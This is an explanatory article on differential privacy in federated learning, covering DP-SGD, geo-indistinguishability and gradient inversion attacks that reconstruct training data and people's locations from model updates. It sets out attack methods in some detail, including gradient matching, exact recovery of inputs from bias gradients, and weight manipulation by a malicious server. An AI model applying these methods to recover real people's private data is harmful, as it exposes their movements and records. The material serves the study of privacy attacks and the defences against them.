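# Differential privacy in federated learning: how DP-SGD and geo-indistinguishability hold up against reconstruction attacks

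## Federated learning, gradients and the promise of differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each participant, or client, trains the model locally and sends a central server only a gradient or a model update, a long list of numbers for how far to shift each of the model's parameters. The server combines the lists from many clients to improve the model. Clients may be phones, or hospitals or banks that cannot pool their records. Researchers at Google coined the term in 2016. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction and smart replies on Android, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard.

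Keeping the raw data on the phone does not fully protect privacy, because the phone computes its gradient from that data, and an attacker can often work backwards from the gradient to the data, including the places a person has been. A reconstruction attack is any attempt to recover training data from what a client or a model reveals. Two families of defence add random noise. DP-SGD adds it to gradients during training, and geo-indistinguishability adds it to locations, in amounts measured in metres. Both grew out of differential privacy (DP), a mathematical definition of what it means for a computation to reveal little about any one person.

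### One round of training

The running example here is a model that predicts where someone will go next. *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models* (2024) lists this task among the most popular uses of federated learning on data about time and place. In the version described by Zheng, Cao and colleagues in *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024), each phone holds a trajectory, which is a list of points, each with a time, a latitude and a longitude. The model takes the points so far and predicts the next one.

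A round starts when the server picks some phones, typically from those that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. These phones download the current model and a training program. Each runs the program on its own trajectory and sends back the result. The server drops phones that take too long, combines the remaining results, updates the model and picks a new set of phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts such systems at roughly 50 to 5,000 phones in a round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days for the whole run.

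What exactly the phone sends depends on the algorithm. The paper that introduced federated learning, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* by McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), has two versions. In FedSGD, phone *k* takes the current parameters *w*, measures the model's average error *F*ₖ(*w*) on its own *n*ₖ points, and computes the gradient *g*ₖ = ∇*F*ₖ(*w*). This vector has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the error grows fastest. The phone sends *g*ₖ, and the server steps the other way:

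*w*_new = *w* − η · Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) · *g*ₖ

Here *n* is the total number of points on all participating phones, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A phone with twice as many points gets twice the weight.

In FedAvg, the phone takes many such steps before it sends anything. If it goes through its data *E* times in batches of *B* points, it takes *E*·*n*ₖ/*B* steps, so a phone with 600 points, batches of 50 and five passes takes 60 steps. It then sends the resulting model, and the server averages the models with the same weights *n*ₖ/*n*. FedAvg was designed to reduce communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with FedSGD.

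FedAvg still reveals information about a phone's data, because the server can subtract the model it sent out from the one that comes back. After a single step, the difference is −η·*g*ₖ, a scaled copy of the gradient. After 60 steps, it is the sum of 60 small updates, each computed from a slightly different model. That sum is messier than a single gradient, but the phone still computed it only from the shared model and its owner's data.

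McMahan and colleagues correctly argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, but they also gave an example of an update that reveals a lot. If a simple language model has a separate parameter for each word, and a phone sends the total gradient over everything its owner has typed, the entries for words the owner never typed are zero, and the nonzero entries identify the words the owner did type. A next-location model with separate parameters for each place would have the same weakness. Avent and colleagues say that basic federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) calls it "an incomplete privacy story".

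Google has since moved away from sending gradients. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, which the server can decrypt only inside a trusted execution environment. This is hardware that hides its memory from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which program it is running. In the older system, phones sent gradients, and cryptography ensured that the server saw only their sum. Both systems also add noise for differential privacy, because secure hardware and cryptography hide individual contributions but don't limit what can be inferred from the finished model.

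### Who might attack, and what they want

In most of the literature, the attacker runs the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly, sending out the real model and collecting the real updates. Someone with access to the server then tries to work out private data from those updates. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as the assumption behind most deployed systems. The attack leaves no trace on the phone, where the round of training is normal.

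*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) defines a malicious server as one that changes the model's weights before sending it out, choosing values that make the returned gradients easier to take apart. In other versions, the server also alters the model's structure. Such changes can expose single training examples far more effectively than passive observation does, but *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) points out that clients who inspect the model may notice them. This protects clients only if they check, and *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes that they trust the server and apply whatever parameters arrive without checking them.

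An outside attacker never sees a gradient and has only the finished model, or perhaps only query access to it. Other clients, and engineers who see successive versions of the model, fall somewhere in between. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, attacked next-location models from the outsider's position. They fed the model 100 randomly chosen places for ten users and recorded which place it predicted next. In 32.5% of the queries it predicted the user's most visited place, although that place made up only 18.7% of those users' data. The model had over-learned people's most visited places, so averaging its answers over many random queries revealed them. The attack needs only queries, so in principle it also applies to federated models.

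Cai and colleagues also tried membership inference, in which the attacker already has a candidate, such as a particular trajectory, and tries only to determine whether it was in the training data. A reconstruction attacker has to produce the trajectory, which is much harder. A random guess about membership is right half the time, whereas in the Cai experiments a random guess at someone's most visited place would succeed about 0.04% of the time, and a random guess at a whole short trajectory about 0.00000001% of the time.

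Anyone who can reconstruct a record exactly can also tell that it was in the data, so a defence that prevents membership inference also prevents exact reconstruction. A defence that prevents only reconstruction may still allow membership inference. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes and Mahloujifar, 2023) notes that people usually interpret differentially private training as a guarantee against membership inference, which by proxy also protects against reconstruction, and that preventing reconstruction alone probably takes less noise.

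### What differential privacy guarantees

NIST, the US standards institute, calls differential privacy the strongest known form of output privacy, meaning protection against what people can learn from the results of a computation. The idea is to compare two worlds that differ only in one person's data, and to demand that the published result look nearly the same in both. Formally, a randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets *D* and *D*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

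Pr(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · Pr(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

ε is the privacy budget. If two datasets differ in one record and δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and at ε = 0 nobody could learn anything about the data from the output.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, illustrates what a value of ε means. Suppose an app asks whether you visited a certain clinic last week. Your phone flips a coin. On tails it answers truthfully. On heads it flips again, and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who went to the clinic answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't answers "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The app's owner can still estimate how common such visits are. If a share *p* of people went, the expected share of "yes" answers is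 1/4 + *p*/2, so 40% "yes" answers point to a true share of about 30%.

To get other values of ε, let the phone tell the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. Say an observer thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance you went to the clinic, and then sees a "yes":

| ε | Factor e^ε | Chance of a truthful answer | Observer's belief after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
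| 1.1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The privacy bound loosens exponentially as ε grows, so ε = 5 permits more leakage than the small number suggests. Randomised response is an extreme example, though, because it uses its entire privacy budget on a single bit. A training run with the same ε may well reveal much less about any one fact, because differential privacy limits only the worst case.

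The other parameter, δ, allows the bound to fail with some small probability, and it should be well below one divided by the number of people in the dataset. For example, a procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001. With a million people in the dataset, it will on average expose one person's complete record.

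Differential privacy also doesn't address harm from patterns shared by many people. If most people who board a certain train at eight get off at the business park, a good next-location model will learn this, and an observer can then make a decent guess about where a commuter is going, even if that commuter's phone never took part in training. Differential privacy limits what one person's participation adds to such guesses, but it can't stop the model from learning the patterns, which is what the model is for.

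### Adjacency, sensitivity, and what happens to a guarantee in use

The meaning of a differential privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as adjacent. They may differ in one record or in all of one user's records. Avent and colleagues use the second definition for federated learning and note that it is stronger. The difference is large for location data. Someone who sleeps at home 200 nights a year contributes 200 nearly identical records, and hiding any one of them hides very little. It follows from the definition that, when δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to *k*·ε for a group of *k* records. For that person's nights at home, ε = 1 per record therefore becomes ε = 200, which is too weak to be of much use.

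The amount of noise a given ε requires depends on sensitivity, the most that the true answer can change between adjacent datasets. Zheng and colleagues write it as Δ*f* = max ‖*f*(*d*) − *f*(*d*′)‖₁, the largest total change over all the entries of the output. If a server publishes how many phones were at the clinic today, adding or removing one user changes the count by at most 1. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and noise with a typical size of 1/ε suffices whether there are a hundred phones or a million. If the server instead publishes the number of visits in a year, and one patient can go 20 times, the sensitivity is 20 and the noise has to be 20 times as large. Nothing in general limits how long the gradient from one odd trajectory can be, so DP-SGD clips each gradient to a maximum length before adding Gaussian noise.

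Two properties make the definition useful against reconstruction attacks. One is that its guarantee survives post-processing, meaning that no computation on a private output can weaken it without using the raw data again. Gradient inversion, in which the attacker searches for data that would have produced the observed gradient, is such a computation. If a phone has sent a properly noised gradient, the bound holds against every inversion method, including future ones, regardless of the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge.

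The other property, composition, is less welcome because privacy budgets add up over repeated releases. Two outputs with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ together have a budget of ε₁ + ε₂, and the δs add in the same way. If the app asks the clinic question 11 times and your phone flips fresh coins each time, the majority answer will be right about 97% of the time, and the total ε will have risen from 1.1 to about 12. DP-SGD depends on methods that give a tighter bound on the total. Training takes thousands of rounds, so it matters how often each phone takes part. Daly and colleagues report that, over 5,000 rounds of training for one English keyboard model, a single device could take part up to eight times under Google's older system and up to three times under the new one, so the new system could meet the same privacy target with much less noise.

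The definition does not specify who adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds it before sending anything. This protects the client even from the server but, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes, reduces accuracy. In central differential privacy, a trusted server collects the true updates and adds noise after combining them, so the guarantee covers only what people see after the noise is added.

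## How training data and locations are reconstructed from gradients

After an ordinary round of training, the server has the model, the parameters the phone started from and the gradient the phone sent back. It can compute the gradient that any made-up data would have produced, so it can try to reconstruct the phone's data by adjusting a guess until its gradient matches the one the phone sent.

### Gradient matching

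This technique, gradient matching, underlies most gradient inversion attacks. The attacker starts with a dummy input *x*′ and a dummy label *y*′, usually random numbers, and computes the gradient *g*′ that they produce in the shared model. A distance function *D* measures how far *g*′ is from the real gradient *g*. The attacker then works out which small change to the dummy would shrink that distance fastest, makes the change, and repeats:

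*x*′ ← *x*′ − η · ∂*D*(*g*′, *g*)/∂*x*′

The attack updates the dummy label in the same way. Unlike in ordinary training, the parameters stay fixed and the data changes. For a next-location model, *x*′ is a guess at where someone has been and *y*′ at where they went next.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They used the ordinary Euclidean distance, *D* = ‖*g*′ − *g*‖₂, and recovered both images and text. According to *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*, their attack works best on small images in small batches. A year later, Geiping and colleagues switched to a distance based on the angle between the two gradients:

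*D* = 1 − (*g*′ · *g*) / (‖*g*′‖ ‖*g*‖)

Cosine distance compares the directions of gradients and ignores their lengths. The attack also used an image prior, a penalty that steers the guess towards what images usually look like. This prior was total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle.

Neither cosine matching nor total variation helps with every kind of data. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attacked models that forecast electricity use from earlier readings. Here the label is itself a curve, typically the next day's consumption, so the attacker has two curves to reconstruct. On one convolutional network, cosine matching recovered the input almost perfectly but got the label wrong, with an error of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2. Euclidean matching brought the label error below 0.0001 because it also uses the length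 of the gradient, which depends on how wrong the model's forecast was. Adding total variation raised the input error from 0.002 to 0.029, since electricity use often jumps from one reading to the next.

Meijer and colleagues built an attack with priors for time series. It penalises curves that don't repeat from one period to the next or that stray from a straight trend. It also uses a second model, trained on similar data, to predict from the gradient the range in which the curve probably lies. Against a temporal convolutional network, which older attacks struggled to invert, its input error on one dataset was 0.10, compared with 0.65 or more for four older gradient-matching attacks.

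### Reading an input straight off the gradient

Some models don't require any search. Suppose the first layer is fully connected, so that each of its neurons takes in every input value. Neuron *i* computes *a*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is its list of weights and *b*ᵢ is its bias, and passes the result on through the rest of the network. The error *L* depends on *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ only through *a*ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

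∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ

∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ = (∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ) · *x*

The attacker doesn't know ∂*L*/∂*a*ᵢ, but it appears in both lines and cancels when the attacker divides one by the other:

*x* = (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) / (∂*L*/∂*b*ᵢ)

Suppose a phone trains on one point whose rescaled latitude and longitude are 0.3 and −0.8, and the unknown factor is 0.5. The server receives weight gradients of 0.15 and −0.40 and a bias gradient of 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers exactly 0.3 and −0.8. This works as long as at least one neuron has a nonzero bias gradient. With the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero whenever *a*ᵢ is negative, this means at least one neuron has to be active.

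Meijer and colleagues show that a similar trick recovers the label if the last layer is fully connected and the model trains on squared error. For a batch of one, the bias gradient of that layer is proportional to the prediction minus the label. The attacker can compute the prediction and subtract the rescaled gradient from it to get the label.

With several examples in a batch, the server receives averaged gradients, and the same division gives a mixture:

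*x*_rec = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ*x*ⱼ / Σⱼ *g*ⱼ

where *g*ⱼ is the bias gradient that example *j* would have produced alone. Take two places on a straight road, a clinic at kilometre 0 and a home at kilometre 10. If their *g* values are equal, the attacker gets kilometre 5. If they are 3 and 1, the result is kilometre 2.5. They can also have opposite signs, and with 3 and −1 the formula gives kilometre −5, which is beyond the clinic and nowhere near either place's midpoint.

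### What makes inversion harder

Large batches are the most obvious obstacle to reconstruction, since more combinations of data could produce the same average gradient. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *ARES* that attacks by an honest-but-curious server are usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 images. In their tests with 256 images, none of the four attacks of this kind produced a recognisable picture. With time series, reconstruction can get worse at much smaller batch sizes. When Meijer and colleagues matched gradients without any prior, the error in the reconstructed inputs rose from 0.08 for a batch of one to 0.47 for two and 0.55 for four. Using their priors reduced the error for a batch of four to about 0.12.

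Some exact methods can separate batches of up to 200 examples by exploiting the structure of the gradient. *No More Guessing* notes that these methods need a batch smaller than the number of input values. Images easily meet this requirement because they have thousands of values, but if the model takes in only a latitude and a longitude, the methods can handle only one point per batch.

Local training is another obstacle, because a FedAvg update combines the gradients of many steps. Gong and colleagues approximate a single gradient by dividing the total change in the model by the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. This should work well if the model changes little during local training. In their tests, which used small local batches of 8 images, it did better than an earlier attack.

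Gradients also reveal less late in training, once the model predicts a phone's data well, because small errors produce small gradients. In the exact formula, the numerator and the denominator both approach zero. By then, however, the phone has already sent the more revealing gradients of the first rounds.

The model's architecture also affects how much an attacker can reconstruct. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, forces the attacker to guess which neurons were off. Meijer and colleagues found recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and compress it into a running summary, the hardest to attack. When they attacked a forecasting model made entirely of recurrent units, they recovered the general trend of the electricity curve but none of its detail.

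An attacker often can't tell whether a reconstruction is right, especially with tabular data. A wrong row of incomes and ages looks much like a correct one, while a blurred face is easy to recognize as a failure. *No More Guessing* suggests that this difficulty has contributed to the impression that tabular data is safer than images.

### What a malicious server adds

A server that chooses the model's weights can remove several of these obstacles. It can give every neuron in a layer the same weights *w* but a different bias. Neuron *i* is then active only for examples with *w* · *x* > −*b*ᵢ, so the biases set thresholds that sort the batch by *w* · *x*. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same examples, except those that fall between the thresholds. When the server subtracts one neuron's gradients from the other's, the shared examples cancel. If exactly one example lies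 in between, dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers it exactly. The cancellation requires both neurons to affect the output in a known, fixed way, so the server sets the later layers to ensure this.

The division recovers only the input to the fully connected layer. In an image model, several convolutional layers usually come first, so many earlier attacks inserted an extra layer at the front, which a client could notice. Gong and colleagues instead use the model's existing fully connected layer. From its gradients they recover each image's activations, the numbers passed on by the earlier layers. They then have to reconstruct the image from these activations, which is difficult because there may be fewer activations than pixels and ReLU has set negative values to zero.

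The method relies on images being compressible. An image that needs thousands of pixel values can be approximated well with far fewer frequency coefficients, as in a JPEG file. The server fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the others to pass their input through unchanged. It then searches for the image with the fewest frequency coefficients that fits the activations.

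Gong and colleagues measured the quality of reconstructed images in decibels, where an increase of 10 means the squared error is ten times smaller. For batches of 32 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, their attack averaged 105 decibels, compared with 19 for the best other attack. For batches of 256, it averaged 42, and no other attack got above 15. The networks had four layers, which is small by current standards.

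Adding up the gradients of many clients before the server sees them doesn't necessarily prevent reconstruction. Gong and colleagues had the server send each of ten clients a model in which a different small set of filters was active and the rest were zero. This put each client's revealing gradients in a different position in the sum, so the server could read them separately. With 320 images spread over the ten clients, the reconstructions averaged 54 decibels.

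*No More Guessing*, from April 2026, shows how an attacker can tell when a reconstruction is correct. The server again sorts records with thresholds, and each pair of neighbouring thresholds encloses a slice of the data. In the next round, the server cuts every occupied slice into thinner ones and redraws the weights of the last layer at random, which changes the proportions in which records mix. If each thin slice contains at most one record, the server can write the old mixture as a combination of the new slices. If two records still share a slice, the old mixture no longer fits, because their proportions have changed. The attacker can therefore certify each isolated record without knowing the true data.

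In the main experiment, a client trained a three-layer network on 2,048 records from a US income dataset. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and certified them all by round 12. The best earlier attack of this type needed 20 rounds even with ideal settings, and after four rounds it had found nearly 1,000 real records but also about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell apart from them. The client used its full dataset for one gradient step in every round, which is the easiest case for the attacker. The certificate also assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent. Three points described only by latitude and longitude never are, so the certificate would be unreliable for a model whose only inputs are coordinates.

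### ST-GIA: reconstructing trajectories

Location data has its own regularities that an attacker can exploit. Zheng and colleagues designed the spatiotemporal gradient inversion attack (ST-GIA) around three of them. They assume the server is honest-but-curious and sees each user's individual gradient.

In the first round, the attack starts from random numbers, as most gradient matching attacks do. In every later round, it starts from the location it reconstructed in the previous round, because people move continuously and the next point is probably close to the last one. The dummy label starts as noise in every round.

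The attack then matches gradients using the Euclidean distance. After each update, if the guess is off the road network, the attack moves it to the nearest point on a road. This keeps the search out of rivers and building sites, although it sometimes pushes the guess away from the best path and adds a few iterations.

Training normally uses each point in a trajectory in several rounds, so the attacker reconstructs the same point several times. As a final step, ST-GIA averages these reconstructions.

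Zheng and colleagues tested these steps separately. Starting from the last round's result raised the success rate by at least 20% compared with a random start, and snapping to the road network also helped a lot. Averaging had a smaller effect, but it adds almost no computation because it happens after the search has finished.

For the main experiment they used three datasets: New York bus records (NYCB), check-ins from Tokyo, and check-ins from Gowalla, a social network on which people shared where they were. They picked 100 users at random from each and took points roughly ten minutes apart. The attack had at most 200 iterations per round. A reconstruction counted as a success if it landed within 500 metres of the true location. Without any defence, the success rates were as follows:

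| Dataset and attack | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYCB, ST-GIA | 89.5% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 70.9% | 59.3% | 42.5% |
| NYCB, 2019 attack | 78.1% | 68.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 33.2% | 26.9% |
| Gowalla, ST-GIA | 56.2% | 53.1% | 31.2% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Gowalla, 2019 attack | 28.1% | 25.2% | 21.8% | 17.3% | 19.1% | 15.3% |

The 2019 attack located more than three quarters of the bus points in the first round without any knowledge of roads or human movement. ST-GIA's extra steps help most in the middle rounds on the bus data, where the older attack's success rate drops quickly. By round 50 on Gowalla, ST-GIA is only about three percentage points ahead.

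The highest figures come from buses, whose fixed routes along roads are close to ideal for an attack that assumes continuous movement and snaps its estimates to a road network. The Gowalla figures are probably a better guide to how well the attack works on people. On that dataset, it located just over half of the points at best.

Zheng and colleagues also tried the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues, which scored 3.1% in the first round on the bus data and zero throughout on Gowalla. These scores are weak evidence about cosine matching in general, because Zheng and colleagues stopped the attack after 200 iterations, and in their experiments it often needed more than 20,000 to become reasonably accurate.

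ST-GIA also tracks the same users from round to round. That would rarely be possible in a large deployment such as Google's keyboard training, where each phone took part in only a few of the thousands of rounds. An attacker would have far fewer reconstructions to average, and a location from hundreds of rounds ago would be a poor starting point, though plain gradient matching on an early round would still work.

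The bus experiment used a recurrent network, the type from which Meijer and colleagues found it hardest to recover data. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Meijer and colleagues were trying to recover a curve of 48 to 96 readings in detail, while ST-GIA only has to recover a pair of coordinates to within 500 metres.

### Adding a language model

The same team extended the attack in *Extracting Spatiotemporal Data from Gradients with Large Language Models*. The new version, ST-GIA+, targets the later rounds, when the gradient no longer contains enough information to determine a location. It supplements the gradient by predicting where the person is likely to be.

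The attacker gives GPT-3.5 the locations reconstructed so far (up to 40 older stays for long-term habits and 5 recent ones for the current trip) and asks for five candidate places. The attacker matches gradients as before, then moves the result to the nearest candidate instead of the nearest road. The final averaging is also more selective, because the attack discards outliers, compares the remaining reconstructed trajectories, and averages only the group that agrees best.

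In round 50 on the bus data, the average error fell from 1,563 to 959, presumably in metres. On Gowalla it fell from 1,693 to 1,247. The error did not fall in round 1, because the model had no earlier reconstructions to work from. In round 10 it fell only from 65 to 61 on the bus data.

These errors don't fit well with the first paper's success rates. If 10.5% of the bus points in round 1 were more than 500 metres off, the average error must have been above 52 metres, but the second paper gives 17 metres. The two papers must have measured slightly different things, so it is safer to compare attacks within one paper than across the two.

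GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a current model could probably propose better candidates, but swapping one in may not be enough. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5 in the same test, possibly because the team reused prompts that other researchers had written for GPT-3.5. The predictor's training data also matters. A conventional prediction model helped the attack more when trained on the same bus data as the federated model than when trained on phone data, and a badly matched predictor could make the attack worse.

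The attack also worked less well on two models that use attention, a mechanism for weighting different parts of a trajectory, than on two simpler recurrent models. The team thinks this is because the attention models learn faster, so their gradients contain less information by any given round.

### Signal maps: recovering the average location

*Location Leakage in Federated Signal Maps* (Bakopoulou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a case in which each gradient covers many locations. Mobile operators want maps of signal strength, which phones can measure as people move around. The federated model predicts signal strength from latitude and longitude, so the training data contains users' locations even though the model isn't meant to predict where they go.

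The main dataset comes from seven phones on a university campus of about 3 square kilometres, over four months. Bakopoulou and colleagues attacked the user with the most measurements, who averaged 3,492 a week over 11 weeks. At the end of each interval, the phone trained on that interval's data and sent its update to the server. The honest-but-curious server ran a cosine matching attack with up to 400,000 iterations, 2,000 times the limit in the ST-GIA experiments.

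The attack found one location per round, close to the average of all the places in the batch. In one example covering a week, it was 20 metres from that average after 500 iterations. It arrived at the same point from each of 20 starting places on the campus.

This is the weighted average from the exact formula above. Bakopoulou and colleagues went on to derive how far it lies from the plain average *x̄* of the batch:

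‖*x*_rec − *x̄*‖ = ‖Σⱼ (*g*ⱼ − *ḡ*)(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)‖ / (*B* · |*ḡ*|)

Here *B* is the number of points and *ḡ* is the average of the *g*ⱼ. If the person stayed in one place, every *x*ⱼ − *x̄* is close to zero and the attacker finds the place almost exactly. A larger spread of locations allows a larger error. The error also grows as *ḡ* approaches zero, which happens when the model has learned the data.

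A user's average location over an hour is usually close to where they were, but their average over a week may be a spot they have never visited. Each attack's score measures how far the reconstructed points would have to move to match the map of real ones, so a lower score means a better attack. Attacks on one-hour rounds scored 5.3 and attacks on one-week rounds scored 7.6, while random points on the campus scored 21.3. Even the weekly rounds revealed the user's home and workplace, because the user spent so much time there.

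To test the effect of learning, the researchers had the phone train repeatedly on the same week of data. The attack kept finding the average location until about round 9. Then the gradients approached zero and its estimates drifted up to a kilometre away.

Ordinary FedAvg gave some protection, but the user's home and workplace were still recognisable. The phone split its week of data into batches of 20 and trained on them five times. The attack's score worsened from about 7.5 to 9.7, and the model's predictions improved. The extra local steps both blurred the gradient and trained the model faster, so there was no trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

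Training alongside other users did little to protect the target. For a second dataset, from London, Bakopoulou and colleagues combined anonymous recordings into artificial users. When the target trained alone with FedAvg, the attack scored 24.1. Lower scores mean a better attack, and adding a background user with most of the city's recordings lowered the score slightly, to 22.5. Users who moved in different areas slowed the model's learning, so the target's gradients stayed informative for longer. Users with similar movements had the opposite effect and raised the score to between 26 and 29. In all these tests, the server could see the target's update separately, so the other users changed the shared model but did not hide the update.

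### Choosing data to mislead the attacker

Since the attack finds an average, a phone can distort the result by changing what is averaged. Bakopoulou and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. In the first, Diverse Batch, the phone groups its measurements into clusters of nearby points and trains only on the central point of each cluster. Thousands of measurements taken at home then count no more than a single one taken at a street corner. This spreads out the locations in the batch, which raises the possible error in the formula above.

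With weekly rounds and a clustering distance of 50 metres, the phone kept only 16 measurements on average, or 0.45% of its data. Combined with FedAvg, this worsened the attack's score to 15.2. The average distance between the guess and the centre of the batch rose to about 350 metres, from 50 or less when the phone took a single step on all its data. In 64% of cases the guess fell outside the campus. With a random sample of the same size, the attack's score was only 7.6, so most of the protection came from which points were kept rather than how few.

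The model's accuracy barely fell, with a typical prediction error of 4.9 decibels. This depended on FedAvg's extra local steps, and with a single step per round the error rose to 8.8 decibels.

The second method, Farthest Batch, takes points from the cluster farthest from the true average, then from the next farthest, until it has enough. With daily rounds and FedAvg, the attacker's guess was on average 844 metres from the true centre, compared with 676 metres for Diverse Batch. The score of 22.9 was slightly worse than the score for the random points on the campus.

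Farthest Batch may protect less than it appears to from these numbers, which measure how well the attacker recovers the person's overall pattern of movement. The selected points are still real places where the person has been. Bakopoulou and colleagues write that privacy is best when the phone selects just one measurement, but if the phone also takes a single gradient step, the server can compute that location directly from the gradient. If the farthest place is a clinic across town, the phone hides the person's home but reveals the clinic. An attacker who knows about the method would also know how to interpret the result.

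Neither method limits what such an attacker can learn. Bakopoulou and colleagues also tried local differential privacy, which does set a limit, by clipping the gradients and adding noise. At ε = 10 the noise protected well against the attack, but it raised the model's prediction error from around 5 decibels to about 25.

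## DP-SGD step by step: clipping, noise and privacy accounting

The two central steps of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) are clipping gradients and adding noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the algorithm its standard form. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step because it is easy to limit how far one record can shift a single gradient. The paper also discusses the simpler option of training normally and adding noise once, to the finished model. However, nobody has a useful general bound on how far one record can shift a neural network's parameters over thousands of steps, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

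### The algorithm

Before training on *N* examples, someone has to choose an average batch size *B*, a clipping length *C*, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and a number of steps *T*. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Put each example in the batch independently, with probability *q* = *B*/*N*.
2. For each example *i* in the batch, compute its own gradient *g*ᵢ.
3. Clip each gradient to length *C*: *ḡ*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / max(1, ‖*g*ᵢ‖/*C*).
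4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate: *s* = Σᵢ *ḡ*ᵢ + N(0, σ²*C*²*I*).
5. Divide by *B* and update the parameters: *w* ← *w* − η · *s*/*B*.

Clipping sets the sensitivity by limiting each example's gradient to length *C*. With *C* = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Adding or removing one example can therefore change the sum of the gradients by at most *C*. Replacing one example with another can change it by up to 2*C*, so a reported ε depends on the definition of adjacency used. Most recent analyses compare a real record with a blank one whose gradient is zero.

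Ordinary training computes only the average gradient of a batch, which is faster. DP-SGD computes each example's gradient and clips it before averaging, so one example can move the average by at most *C*/*B*. If the algorithm clipped only the average, one very long gradient could reverse its direction and move it by up to 2*C*, and hiding that example's effect would take far more noise.

Clipping alone gives no differential privacy. It involves no randomness, so if two datasets produce different clipped sums, anyone who sees the result can tell them apart with certainty. Clipping also doesn't stop the simplest reconstruction attack, in which the attacker divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient. It multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, which cancels in the division. In the earlier example of a phone with one point, clipping the gradient to length 0.1 shrinks all three numbers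 to about 15% of their original size, and the division still returns 0.3 and −0.8. Clipping doesn't hinder cosine matching either.

The noise added in step 4 provides the privacy guarantee. Its size depends on *C* and σ but not on the batch size, so dividing by a larger batch size in step 5 leaves less noise in the average. Step 5 always divides by the planned batch size because the actual number of examples varies from step to step and would reveal a little about who was included.

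A small *C* reduces the noise but distorts the gradient. Clipping shortens only gradients longer than *C*, so the average may point in quite a different direction from the true one. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients. They found that accuracy depended heavily on batch size and was highest at roughly √*N*. Trying several settings on the same private data also uses up privacy budget, which is easy to forget when reading a reported ε.

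### How the noise grows with the model

DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the size of the model. If each of *p* coordinates has noise with standard deviation σ*C*, the noise vector has a length of about σ*C*√*p*. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, used a small image classifier with 13,700 parameters. For *C* = σ = 1, the noise on a model of that size has length √13,700 ≈ 117, while one example contributes at most 1. Larger models have much longer noise vectors:

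| Parameters | Length of the noise | After dividing by a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,700 | 117 | 0.91 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 7.8 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 78 |

The average of 128 clipped gradients has length at most 1, and usually much less because the gradients partly cancel. In the million-parameter model, the noise in a single update is therefore at least eight times as long as the average gradient.

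Training can still work because the noise points in a random direction. Its standard deviation along any one direction, including the one that reduces the model's error, is 1 before the division, regardless of the number of parameters. The noise also tends to cancel over many steps, while the gradients continue to point in similar directions. Abadi and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 2, compared with 98.3% without differential privacy, and widening the network did not reduce accuracy.

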